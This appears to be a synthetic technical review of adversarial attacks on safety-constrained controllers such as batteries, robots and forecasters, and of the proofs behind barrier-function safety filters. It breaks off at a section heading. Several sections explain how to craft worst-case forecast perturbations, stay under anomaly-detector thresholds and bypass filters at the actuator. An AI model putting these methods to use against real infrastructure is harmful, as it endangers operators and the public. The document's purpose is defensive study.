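# Adversarial attacks on safety-constrained controllers and the limits of verified safety filters

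## Controllers with limits, safety filters, and what an attacker can change

A safety-constrained controller is a program that runs a physical system, such as a battery, a drone or a robot arm, at low cost while keeping it inside stated limits. Many of these controllers use a safety filter, a separate module that checks each command and corrects any that would break a limit. Some filters come with a mathematical proof that the system will always stay inside its limits, under stated assumptions about the model, the sensors and the motors. An attacker who can falsify part of the data may still be able to make the system expensive to run or push it past a limit. Control engineers, machine learning researchers and computer security researchers all study this problem, sometimes using different terms for the same things.

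### The control loop

Engineers call the system under control the *plant*. The plant's *state* is the set of numbers that affect what happens next, such as the charge in a battery, or the position and speed of every joint of a robot. Sensors turn the state into *measurements*, which are usually noisy and incomplete. The software uses these measurements to compute a *state estimate*. The controller combines the estimate with the task and issues a *command*. The actuators (motors, valves, power electronics) carry out the command, the state changes, and the cycle starts again.

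Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, write the loop as two equations. Apart from the choice of letters they are:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = m(x_k, v_k)$$

Here $k$ is the time step, $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command, $y$ is the measurement, $w$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and $v$ is sensor noise. The controller is a rule that computes $u_k$ from $y_k$ and a reference signal $r_k$ that describes the task. The system's physical behavior depends on $x$, but the software receives only $y$, so falsified sensor readings can lead it to issue commands that are unsafe in the true state.

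### Operating cost and constraints

*Operating cost* is the quantity the controller is designed to keep low, such as energy, wear or tracking error. It is separate from a *constraint*, which is a limit that the state or the command must stay within at all times.

*Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) studies an operator who stores electricity to meet demand. Each hour, the operating cost increases by the squared distance of the charge from half-full plus the squared amount of charging or discharging. The first term is included because a half-full battery leaves the operator free to switch between markets, and the second because heavy cycling wears the battery out. In a small example with invented numbers and no demand, a 20 kWh battery starts at 10 kWh, must stay between 2 and 18 kWh, and must never charge or discharge faster than 5 kW. One controller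 alternates between charging at 4 kW for an hour and discharging at 4 kW for an hour, for ten hours in total. It breaks no limit and has an operating cost of 240. Another controller does nothing for nine hours and then charges at 6 kW for one. Its operating cost is only 72, but it breaks the charging limit.

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a control policy "tempting" if it performs better at the task than the best policy that respects the constraint. They give a short proof that every tempting policy violates the constraint. A self-driving car that has to arrive quickly without hitting anything constantly faces this trade-off between performance and safety.

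An attacker can therefore mount a *cost attack*, which raises operating cost while the constraints still hold, or a *constraint attack*, which pushes the system to a constraint or past it. Li and colleagues build both by finding the forged demand forecast, within a fixed distance of the true one, that maximizes a chosen target. The target is the increase in operating cost for a cost attack, and either the largest single command or the total of all charging and discharging for a constraint attack. In their tests, the constraint attacks did not necessarily raise operating cost, so an operator who monitors only cost could miss them. They also note a third outcome, in which the forged data leave the controller with a planning problem that has no solution.

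### Three ways to respect a limit

The oldest of the three approaches puts the limits into the optimisation. In *model predictive control*, the controller predicts the plant's behaviour over some horizon, perhaps the next day, and looks for the sequence of commands that best meets its objective while keeping every predicted state and command within limits. It carries out the first command, takes a new measurement and plans again. The limits hold in the plan, but they hold in the plant only as far as the model and forecasts are right. Sometimes no sequence meets every limit, and the problem is then infeasible. A common remedy, which Schoellig and colleagues describe, is to let the controller exceed a limit and add a penalty for doing so. In well-behaved (convex) problems, a large enough penalty makes the controller break a limit only when it cannot keep it.

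*Safe reinforcement learning* trains a policy to respect the limits. The learning program tries out commands, mostly in a simulator, collects a reward for doing the task, and also keeps a count $c$ of constraint violations. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} c(x_k, u_k)\right] \le d$$

where $d$ is the number of violations the designer will tolerate. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many runs, and this is a real weakness. With $d = 1$, a policy passes if it has ninety-nine clean episodes and then one with a hundred violations. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees that come with the plainest form of reinforcement learning, the kind that uses no model of the plant, as "none intrinsic". Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, survey attempts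 to do better by building mathematical safety certificates into the reward, the training objective or a filter behind the policy.

That filter is the third approach. A *nominal controller* does the task and need not know anything about safety. The *safety filter* takes its command $u_{\text{nom}}$ and solves a small problem of its own:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to a safety condition on } u$$

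The filter passes a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. If the nominal controller commands 6 kW from the battery, the filter sends 5 kW. Most systems are harder than this, because a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed, but it cannot stop in time. So the filter needs a *safe set*, the states from which it can keep satisfying the constraints forever. Designers compute that set in advance, describe it with a barrier function, or have the filter find a backup plan at every step. Filters are attractive in practice because one filter can work with many controllers, including learned ones that nobody can fully analyse.

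The filter's optimisation problem does not include operating cost. The filter minimises the distance to the nominal command, so a wasteful command inside the limits passes through unchanged. In the battery example, the filter would stop the cheap controller in its tenth hour but would not change the expensive controller's commands in any of the ten hours.

### Two meanings of "cost"

In control engineering, "cost" means expense, such as energy, wear or error. In safe reinforcement learning, the task has a reward, and "cost" refers to constraint violations. Liu and colleagues define it as the cost "for violating the constraint", and *SGPC* (2026), a method for training safe policies, still uses the word that way. Both senses can appear in one document. Schoellig and colleagues use "stage cost" in their section on stability and "safety costs" in their section on constrained learning, and the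 two are unrelated.

The two meanings of "cost" are easiest to confuse in the names of attacks. The "maximum cost" attack of Liu and colleagues is a constraint attack, because it makes a policy violate its constraint as much as possible. The "cost adversarial attack" of Li and colleagues makes the battery expensive to run, so it is a cost attack. From here on, *operating cost* means expense, and *violation score* means the count or sum of violations in an episode.

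### Where an attacker can get in

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Does a filter stand between the attacker and the plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and other outside data | The demand, price or weather figures used for planning | Yes |
| Sensor readings | The measurement $y$ | Yes, but it works from the same false readings |
| Task requests | The goal $r$ | Yes, and its readings are true |
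| Command before the filter | The nominal command | Yes |
| Actuator after the filter | The command the plant receives | No |

**Outside data.** In the battery study, the attacker forges the demand forecast without altering the plant or the software. The controller has the battery's exact charge but plans for the wrong demand, and the true demand then determines how the charge changes. Li and colleagues used no separate filter because the limits were part of the optimisation. A filter placed after such a controller would use the true charge and could still correct a command that was about to break a limit. That protection would be weaker if the filter also made predictions from the forged forecast.

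**Sensor readings.** The filter still checks each command, but it uses a false reading to do so. Suppose a 20 kWh battery holds 17 kWh, and the attacker makes the gauge show 13. The nominal controller commands 3 kW of charging for an hour. The filter predicts a charge of 16 kWh, below the 18 kWh ceiling, and passes the command, so the battery ends up at 20 kWh. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, observe that most work on safety filters assumes perfect state information. They consider this assumption especially risky when a neural network estimates the state from camera images, because small changes to an image can shift the estimate by a large amount.

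One defence is to replace the single state estimate with a set of possible states. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a filter that accepts a command only if it meets the safety condition for every state in the *plausible set*, all the states that fit the measurements given a bound on what the attacker can falsify. If that bound is 4 kWh for the battery, a reading of 13 kWh means the true charge could be anywhere from 9 to 17 kWh, and the filter can allow at most 1 kW of charging for the next hour. This keeps the battery safe, but the same 1 kW limit applies when nobody is attacking and the reading of 13 kWh is correct. Those 4 kWh are *constraint margin*, room below the limit that the operator gives up in exchange for protection.

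**Task requests.** In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) attack humanoid robots using only ordinary requests. The attacker is one of the people the robot serves, such as a hospital visitor who asks it to fetch a glass of water on its way to a patient. The robot can do either task on its own. If it does the errand first, the original task fails, because the errand leaves the robot in a posture from which the filter either cannot prevent a collision or cannot let the robot finish. The sensor readings are correct throughout, and the filter runs as designed.

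**The command before the filter.** Safety filters are designed to correct unsafe commands, whether they come from a hijacked nominal controller or a badly trained one, but the filter has to sit after the point of attack. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) models a plant and a controller joined by a network, on which the attacker can alter measurements sent to the controller and commands sent to the plant. A filter at the controller's end of that network can't correct commands that are altered after they leave it. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) therefore places the filter just before the actuators, where altered commands have to pass through it. The design also covers the case in which some commands bypass the filter. Its guarantee is about where the system settles in the long run,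 which is weaker than a guarantee about every moment along the way.

**The actuator after the filter.** An attacker who controls an actuator directly bypasses the safety filter. Garg (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, assumes the attacker can set some actuators to arbitrary values and uses the healthy ones to keep the system safe. The controller becomes conservative only after it detects an attack, which avoids constant caution but requires quick detection. This category also includes physical interference. Teixeira and colleagues cite an attack on an irrigation system that combined pumping water out with falsifying the level readings.

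### How strong an attacker to assume

Any controller fails against an attacker who can change everything, so researchers set a *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make to a signal. They measure this change in a stated norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into one number. Li and colleagues use the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Rober and colleagues use the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest single change.

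Two attacks with the same budget can differ considerably in strength if the budget is measured in different norms. Li's electricity forecasts have 120 hourly values, and the smallest budget in those tests is 2. Under the $L_2$ norm, the attacker can shift one hour by 2 or every hour by about 0.18. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the same budget would allow a shift of 2 in every hour, which is eleven times as large in $L_2$ terms.

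The usual reason for an attacker to keep to a budget is stealth, since a forecast close to the true one will get past a human inspector or an automatic anomaly detector. This assumes a patient attacker, and one who needs to succeed only once may not keep to the budget. Teixeira and colleagues tie the limit to the detector's alarm, which goes off when a measurement differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold. The attacker tries to stay below that threshold. Garg instead lets the attacker hijack only some of the actuators, but puts no limit on the values.

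Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. In a *replay attack*, the attacker records genuine sensor data and plays them back later. This requires access to the sensors but no knowledge of the plant. Teixeira and colleagues introduce a bias injection attack, which adds a carefully chosen offset to the data and requires limited knowledge of the model but none of the current state. Their covert attack requires full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector. Security researchers call attacks with full knowledge, such as the battery attack, *white-box*.

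An attacker can know a great deal about a system and have very little access to it. The attacker in Bao and colleagues knows the filter's settings, the position of the obstacles and the robot's task, perhaps from taking apart an identical robot bought on the open market, which is plausible if the robot is mass-produced. This attacker can rehearse in a simulator, but during the attack can only submit a request, like any other user. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same access and budget. An attack that needs full information, however, may be out of reach for most people who would want to use it.

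### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof is the only evidence that covers every case in a stated set, including attacks nobody has thought of. *Verified* means only that a property has been proved for every state in the set, under stated assumptions. Rober and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the true state in the safe set if it starts there and two further assumptions hold. An engineer can check one of these before deployment, but the other has to be checked while the system runs because it depends on how the neural network responds to the current image. If an attack breaks an assumption, the theorem no longer applies.

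Simulations are easy to run, and a single failure refutes a claim that the simulated model is safe. Runs without a failure are much weaker evidence of safety. Rober and colleagues ran 100,000 randomly disturbed trajectories to check their theorem in one example. Even if none of 100,000 independent runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to random disturbances, whereas an attacker will search for disturbances that cause failure.

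Experiments on hardware test whether an attack survives friction, delay and noise that the simulator left out. Bao and colleagues made a Unitree G1 humanoid robot collide while it carried out its tasks, and Teixeira and colleagues ran four of their attacks on a wirelessly controlled laboratory rig of four water tanks. Such results show whether an attack is physically possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere, because each comes from a few runs on one machine in one room.

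Only records from deployed systems can show that someone with the motive and access carried out an attack, and what damage it did. They are also the hardest evidence to interpret, because owners have reasons to keep quiet, nobody knows how many attempts failed, and investigators have to reconstruct the cause from whatever logs survive. Two years after the discovery of Stuxnet, the best-known malware aimed at industrial controllers, Teixeira and colleagues still wrote that it had "supposedly" infected a control system.

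## Calculated attacks: the forecast errors that do the most harm

Two demand forecast errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage to a battery operator's plan. Li and colleagues worked out which error of a given size does the most damage when the system is linear and the operating cost is quadratic, as it is for their battery. Their result is exact, and in small cases it can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

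### A battery with one or two hours to plan

Suppose a battery starts half-full, where the operator wants it. Demand will draw 4 units over the next hour, and the controller can put back $u$ units. At the end of the hour, the battery is $x_1 = 4 - u$ units short of half-full. The operating cost has the same form as before, $x_1^2 + u^2$. The best command is $u = 2$, at a cost of 8.

Now an attacker adds an error $e$ to the forecast. The controller sees a demand of $4 + e$ and charges by $2 + e/2$. Real demand is still 4, so the shortfall is $2 - e/2$ and the operating cost is

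$$\left(2 - \tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2 + \left(2 + \tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2 = 8 + \tfrac{e^2}{2}$$

A forecast of 6 raises the cost to 10, and so does a forecast of 2. Doubling the error quadruples the damage.

With only one hour, the attacker has nothing to choose except the size of the error and its sign. Give the battery a second hour with the same costs, let the controller fix both commands at the start, and call the two forecast errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. The same steps then give an added cost of

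$$1.4\,e_1^2 + 1.6\,e_1 e_2 + 0.6\,e_2^2$$

An attacker with a perturbation budget of 2 in the $L_2$ norm does the most harm by overstating demand by 1.70 in the first hour and 1.05 in the second, which adds 7.6 to the cost. Overstating demand by 1.05 and then understating it by 1.70 uses the same budget but adds only 0.4, because the two errors largely cancel in the battery. The first hour matters more than the second because a wrong charge after one hour is still there an hour later.

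### The worst error for any linear controller

Li and colleagues write the general system as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C S_t$$

where $S_t$ is the outside demand at time $t$ and the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe how the current state, the command and the demand lead to the next state. The operating cost is the sum of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$ over the planning horizon, so $Q$ sets the price of being away from the set point and $R$ sets the price of acting. This is the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard textbook controller, with a forecast added.

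Next, stack all the commands into one long vector $u$ and all the demands into another, $S$. Every future state is a linear function of these two vectors and the starting state $x_0$, so the total cost is quadratic in $u$:

$$J = u^\top K u + 2\,k(x_0, S)^\top u + \text{constant}$$

The matrix $K$ depends only on the system and the weights, and $k$ is linear in $x_0$ and $S$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best commands, $u^* = -K^{-1}k(x_0, S)$. A controller with a forged forecast $\hat S$ does the same calculation with the wrong demand. When one subtracts the two answers, the starting state drops out:

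$$\hat u^* - u^* = -K^{-1}L(\hat S - S)$$

Here $L$ is another fixed matrix. The command error is therefore linear in the forecast error. The cost behaves differently, because $u^*$ sits at the bottom of a bowl, where the slope is zero. Moving away from it raises the cost only by the square of the distance, weighted by $K$:

$$\Delta J = (\hat u^* - u^*)^\top K (\hat u^* - u^*) = (\hat S - S)^\top \Psi (\hat S - S), \qquad \Psi = L^\top K^{-1} L$$

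The attacker wants the error of length at most $\delta$ that makes this as large as possible. An *eigenvector* of $\Psi$ is a pattern of errors over time that $\Psi$ only stretches or shrinks, and its *eigenvalue* is the stretching factor. Any forecast error is a mixture of these patterns, and each pattern adds its own eigenvalue times its squared size to the cost. So the attacker should spend the whole budget on the pattern $v_1$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$:

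$$\hat S = S \pm \delta v_1, \qquad \Delta J = \delta^2 \lambda_1$$

For the one-hour battery, $\Psi$ is simply $\tfrac12$. For the two-hour battery $\lambda_1$ is 1.89, which is where the 7.6 came from.

Neither $S$ nor $x_0$ appears in $\Psi$, so the attacker can work out the pattern in advance and add it to any forecast without reading the forecast or knowing how full the battery is. (An attacker who has to replace the whole forecast, rather than add to it, does need the original.) The attacker must know the system matrices and the weights. For a single battery with fixed weights, the attacker needs to know less, because changing $Q$ and $R$ changes how much the attack harms the operator but not which pattern is worst.

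### How much of the 8,500% would survive in practice

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 120-hour series of hourly demand data from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. They used a toy battery model with one state, one command and every parameter equal to 1 or −1. Budgets of 2, 7 and 20 raised operating cost by 85%, 1,000% and 8,500% on average. On shorter synthetic series, budgets of 0.3, 1 and 3 raised it by 7.4%, 82% and 740%. In both sets, multiplying the budget by ten multiplied the percentage increase by a hundred, as the formula predicts.

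An attacker who knows the system can do much more harm than random noise of the same size. With the parameters of the PJM test, $\lambda_1$ is about 5,900, while the average of all 120 eigenvalues is about 60. The average determines the harm from random noise, because the noise spreads over all the patterns. A random error of size 20 would therefore do about as much harm as a calculated error of size 2.

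The most harmful error pattern overstates demand in every hour or understates it in every hour. The error is largest in the first hour and shrinks to almost nothing by the last. At a budget of 20, it starts at about 2.6 units. The published percentages imply a typical demand of roughly 15 units an hour, since a controller with a correct forecast mostly replaces what demand removes and incurs a penalty of about the square of that amount. The attack behind the 8,500% figure therefore begins by misstating demand by about 17%. Li and colleagues describe their perturbations as "very miniscule to the human eye". That description seems fair for the smallest budget, where the error starts below 2%, but an operator who has yesterday's figures might well notice an error of 17%.

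A bigger problem with the headline number is that, in its derivation, the controller fixes all 120 commands at the start, using one forecast and the initial charge, and never measures the charge again. The hourly errors therefore add up in the battery. By the end, the charge is almost 200 units from where it should be, or about thirteen hours of demand. The theorem also has no capacity limit to stop the drift.

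A model predictive controller with the same weights, replanning every hour from the measured charge, would settle about $1.6e$ from its set point under a steady forecast error $e$. This would add about $2.6e^2$ to the cost each hour. The forged series with a budget of 20 would then raise operating cost by roughly 4%. An attacker who could forge a new forecast each time the controller replans might raise it further. Still, the 8,500% figure mostly measures the harm of running a battery for five days without checking its charge.

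The theorem still holds. For a controller that replans, the calculation has the same form but uses a different matrix, and the worst errors are still those that push in the same direction hour after hour. An attacker can do much less harm when the controller gets frequent feedback.

### Pushing a command to its limit

The eigenvector formula stops working once the controller has constraints, because there is then usually no formula for the best commands, only a program that finds them. Li and colleagues get round this by treating the program as a function. The forecast goes in, the commands come out, and a slight change in the forecast produces a slight change in the commands. For a convex problem, software can compute these rates of change directly, by differentiating the equations that the best commands must satisfy. The attacker picks a target $h$, such as the largest command in the plan,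 finds its gradient with respect to the forecast, and moves the forecast a distance $\delta$ in that direction:

$$\hat S \approx S + \delta\,\frac{\nabla h}{\|\nabla h\|}$$

In the one-hour battery, the command is half the forecast, so the gradient is $\tfrac12$. If the charging limit is 3, a forecast of 6 takes the command exactly to the limit. A forecast of 8 has no further effect, because the optimiser returns 3 again. This is why the attacks on commands use up the constraint margin but don't violate the limits.

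Limits on the state are less secure because they depend on the forecast. For example, the shortfall in the one-hour battery might be limited to 2.5. A controller that expects a demand of 2 charges by 1 and predicts a shortfall of 1. If demand is higher than forecast and the real shortfall is 3, the limit is broken. Li and colleagues did not measure violations of this kind; both of their targets are functions of the commands.

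Following the gradient also fails wherever the gradient is zero. In the cost attack, the added cost $e^2/2$ is flat at $e = 0$, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker starting from the true forecast which way to move, although either direction would raise the cost. The eigenvector method avoids this problem by using the curvature of the cost instead of its slope. Li and colleagues note that computing the curvature through a general convex optimiser is still an open research problem. A cruder fix is to start from a small random error, where the slope is no longer zero, and climb in many steps, but this may end at a local maximum instead of the worst forecast.

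On the PJM data, budgets of 2, 7 and 20 raised the peak command by 5.5%, 20% and 53%. At the largest budget, every series had hit the command limit. The attack on total charging and discharging raised that total by 1.2%, 4.3% and 12% (the 13% in the abstract is for the synthetic series). Both increases grow roughly in proportion to the budget, whereas added cost grows with its square, so these percentages can't be compared directly with those for attacks on cost.

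The best way to alter the forecast also depends on the target. A peak command depends almost entirely on the forecast for the hours around it. In this battery, the influence of a forecast drops by more than half with each hour of distance, so the attacker puts the whole budget into a short burst around the existing peak. The total depends about equally on every hour, so an attacker targeting it shifts the entire series. A budget of 20 spread evenly over 120 hours is 1.8 units an hour, which is 12% of a typical demand of 15 and matches the reported result.

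Li and colleagues conclude that attacks on cost and attacks on constraints are independent. That is reasonable for the peak command, since a burst is over in a few hours and does little lasting damage to the plan. It looks too strong for total energy. An even shift in the forecast makes the charge drift just as the cost attack does, and as long as no limit interferes, its added cost under the formula is about four-fifths of the maximum. An operator who watches operating cost would have a decent chance of catching this shift.

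### When the attacker already controls the commands

An attacker who has taken over the commands does not need to forge a forecast. Earlier work on such attackers reversed the objective of the victim's predictive controller, so that it picked the commands with the highest operating cost instead of the lowest. In *A Constraints-aware Antagonistic Controller with Disturbance-adaptive Attacks*, Siyyal, Maestre and colleagues (2025) object that this can miss easier ways to break a limit. Their attacker tries to break the limit directly, whether or not the cost is high.

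They show the difference on a system with a single number that must stay between −5 and 5 and that a command can change by at most 1 per step. The cost-maximising attacker pushes the number up at every step, and their attacker pushes it down. The cost at the last step is 50.4 for the first and 47.3 for the second. This establishes that the highest-cost trajectory isn't the only one that leaves the safe range, but a steady push in either direction would have left it anyway, and the 6% difference in cost is small. In their simulated quadrotor, the two attacks look much the same, and both tip the vehicle to 90 degrees.

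Siyyal and colleagues give the optimiser an allowance for exceeding each limit, but the constraint as written only permits a violation. It does not support their argument that an allowance of at least one unit forces a violation of at least one unit. The attack can also take a lot of computation, because the attacker checks every combination of extreme commands, and a quadrotor with four rotors and a five-step plan has about a million combinations.

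### Forging the forecast through its inputs

Li and colleagues assume the attacker can change the forecast directly. More often, a statistical model produces the forecast, and the attacker can change only the model's inputs. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers a utility that restores power after an outage using forecasts of how much power each area will draw. The attacker alters public weather data, which are easier to tamper with than the utility's own records. The resulting restoration plan works for the false forecast but can be infeasible under the actual load.

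For a linear forecaster, the mathematics is close to the battery case. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, write the forecast as $Hz$, where $z$ is the input history and $H$ is a matrix (notation changed). They prove that the input change with the largest effect on the forecast lies along the leading singular vector of $H$, which is the leading eigenvector of $H^\top H$. But an attacker who wants to damage a controller cares about operating cost, not forecast error. Combining this with the battery result shows that an input change $\varepsilon$ adds $(H\varepsilon)^\top \Psi (H\varepsilon)$ to the cost, so the attacker should use the leading eigenvector of $H^\top \Psi H$. The two directions can be far apart, so an attack that makes the forecast as wrong as possible may use most of its budget on errors that the battery cancels out.

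Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, simulate factories that save money by shifting production to hours when electricity is cheap. A neural network forecasts German day-ahead prices from the expected load, wind and solar generation and the previous day's prices, and the attacker makes small changes to those inputs. One attack steers the forecast towards a mirror image of the day's price profile, exaggerated threefold, so that the factory buys at the worst times. If the average price is 100, the attack aims for a forecast of −20 in an hour when the price is 140, and 220 in an hour when it is 60. Kortmann and Cramer also remove any solar generation at night from the altered inputs, because it would reveal the attack.

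When the changes to the price forecast were small enough to be hard for a person to spot, the factories kept about 90% of the financial advantage of flexible production. Kortmann and Cramer found that the damage depended more on the direction of the perturbation than on its size. Their attacks target the price forecast without taking into account how the production schedule responds to it, which amounts to using $H$ but not $\Psi$. They call for attacks that include the schedule's sensitivities, and such attacks could well remove more than a tenth of that advantage.

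### How easily current forecasting models bend

Many operators may soon get their forecasts from *time-series foundation models*, which are large networks trained on data from many fields that can forecast a new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them on eight datasets. They used a gradient attack, which needs full access to the model, and a query attack, which only submits inputs and looks at the resulting forecasts. On the electricity dataset, these attacks added the following amounts of error, as a multiple of the model's normal error:

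| Model | Gradient attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.53 |
| Chronos | not run | 0.05 |

The results vary very widely between models. They are also averages over several budgets, the largest of which let the attacker change every input point by as much as the variance of the series. For data scaled to a variance of 1, that allows a large change of up to one standard deviation.

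A low score in the gradient column can mean that the attack missed a weakness. The query attack uses less information, yet it did more damage to TimeMoE than the gradient attack on all eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's internal switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradient. The flat spot in the battery's cost causes the same trouble for gradient attacks. The evidence that UniTS is robust is more convincing, because the model held up fairly well against both attacks.

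Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer forecasts towards chosen shapes. Scaling or shifting a whole forecast worked better than changing a few selected hours. For the battery, this means the easiest errors to induce, which run in the same direction for many hours, are close to the ones that cost the most. The short burst that drives up a peak command is harder to produce. These tests did not include a controller, so how much a real operator would lose is a guess.

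The most vulnerable input points were generally the most recent ones, so tampering with the last few readings may be enough. Longer input histories improved ordinary accuracy but gave the attacker more points to change. When the attacker could change half the points, going from 128 to 512 time steps raised the error more than sevenfold. *INTARG* (2026) describes an attack that alters inputs only when the forecasting model's confidence and the expected error are both high. The attack raised prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42 while changing fewer than 10% of time steps.

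Attackers may not need to query the model. Anand and Pappas scale the input series up or down while keeping it just below an anomaly detector's alarm threshold. On daily US birth data, this produced an average error of 922, compared with 380 for a gradient attack. However, the gradient attack can be weak when its steps are small, and on electricity data the two attacks produced about the same error. The scaling attack also requires the detector's threshold and the true values the forecaster is trying to predict, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

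### Training forecasters against an attacker

One defence is to let the forecaster practise. Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali (2022), in *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control*, train two neural networks against each other. The adversary alters the history that the forecaster sees, and the forecaster tries to predict well anyway. Both networks work on the same score:

$$\mathcal{J} = \Delta J + \lambda_f \|\text{forecast error}\|^2 - \lambda_a \|\text{change to the history}\|^2$$

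The forecaster minimizes the objective and the adversary maximizes it. The first term is the added operating cost, so the adversary learns which forecast errors raise the controller's operating cost. The last term penalizes large perturbations instead of capping them with a fixed budget.

The tests used synthetic series and recorded lane changes from a driving simulator. On data unlike the training data, the forecaster's score was better than that of a forecaster trained with random noise, by 50.81% on noisier series and by 30.14% on cars going faster than 35 metres per second. On data like the training data, it did slightly worse. It did much better under attack, but the attacker was the same adversary it had trained with.

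The training searches for a point where neither network can improve by a small change to its own parameters. A very different attack might still succeed, and the method does not bound the harm that a new attacker could do. Agarwal and colleagues also report that training is slow and sensitive to the choice of $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_a$.

Anand and Pappas, like Teixeira and colleagues, limit the adversary by the detector's alarm instead of by the size of the change. For electricity demand, training against this adversary gave about 10% less error per unit of attack than training against one with a size limit. Their results on other data are less encouraging. For river flow, retraining made the forecaster more accurate but easier to mislead. Its error fell from 10.62 to 7.35 with no attack and from 12.06 to 10.10 under attack, so the attack added 2.75 to the retrained forecaster's error, compared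 with 1.44 for the original.

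## Proofs of safety: what a verified filter guarantees and on what conditions

Unlike adversarial training, a verified safety filter provides a proven bound on an attacker's effect, but the bound covers only constraint violations, not operating cost. If the filter's assumptions hold, the system stays within its limits whatever the nominal controller commands, even if an attacker has manipulated the forecast that controller uses. The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in ensuring that the assumptions hold.

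### From the edge of the safe set inwards

A set of states is *invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves. It is *control invariant* if there is always an allowed command that keeps the system inside. A filter's safe set must be control invariant. The designer looks for such a set within the constraints and describes it with a barrier function $h$, positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside.

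In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo showed that checking a set's edge is enough to prove that a system starting inside the set stays inside. In the version given in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the set is invariant exactly when $\dot h$, the rate of change of $h$, is zero or positive at every point where $h = 0$. The system can leave only by crossing the edge, and it can't cross if $h$ isn't falling there.

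Nagumo's test depends on two technical conditions that are easy to overlook. First, the gradient of $h$ must not be zero on the edge of the safe set. For a position limit of 10, the function $(10-x)^3$ describes the same safe set as $10-x$, but at $x = 10$ its rate of change is zero at any speed, so a system could pass the test and still cross the limit. Second, the velocity must be a *Lipschitz* function of the state, which means roughly that a small change in the state changes the velocity by at most a proportional amount. A system that moves at speed $\sqrt{|x-10|}$ has zero velocity at the limit and passes the test, but its equation allows it either to stay at 10 or to leave the safe set along $x = 10 + t^2/4$.

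Nagumo's condition gives a controller little guidance because it restricts the system only at the boundary of the safe set. Earlier researchers extended it inwards by requiring $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout the set. That is too strict, since it prevents the system from ever moving closer to the boundary. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $\dot x = -x$ with the constraint $x \ge 0$. The state approaches zero but never crosses it, yet no barrier function can prove this under the stricter condition.

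The modern barrier condition lets $h$ fall, but more and more slowly as the limit approaches:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. (The general theorem allows any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h = 0$.) The main step of the proof is that if the condition always holds, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never becomes negative.

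For many machines the equations of motion have the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ is the *drift*, the motion when the command is zero. The barrier condition is then linear in the command $u$, so the filter's problem is a *quadratic program*, a type that computers solve quickly and reliably:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h^\top \big(f + g u\big) \ge -\alpha h$$

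The set $U$ contains the commands that the actuators can carry out. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) includes $U$ in the program, as above. Ames and colleagues omit it, which gives a neat formula for the answer but assumes that the actuators have no limits.

The main theorem in Ames and colleagues has these premises:

1. The function $h$ is continuously differentiable, and its gradient is not zero anywhere on the edge of the safe set.
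2. At every state in a region around the safe set, at least one allowed command meets the barrier condition.
3. The controller always issues such a command, and the command is a Lipschitz function of the state.
4. The system starts in the safe set.

It then never leaves. If something outside the model pushes it out, the same controller brings it back, provided it is still in the region covered by the second premise.

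Ames and colleagues also give a converse. If the safe set is closed and bounded, its boundary meets the gradient condition, and at least one controller can keep the system inside, then $h$ meets the barrier condition for some suitable function of $h$ on the right-hand side. In principle, then, the method works for every such set, but finding the set and that function is a separate problem.

The theorem guarantees only that the system stays in the safe set. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies filtered systems that satisfy every safety constraint but still get stuck at an unintended resting point, circle forever or have states that grow without bound.

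### A cart with a position limit of 10

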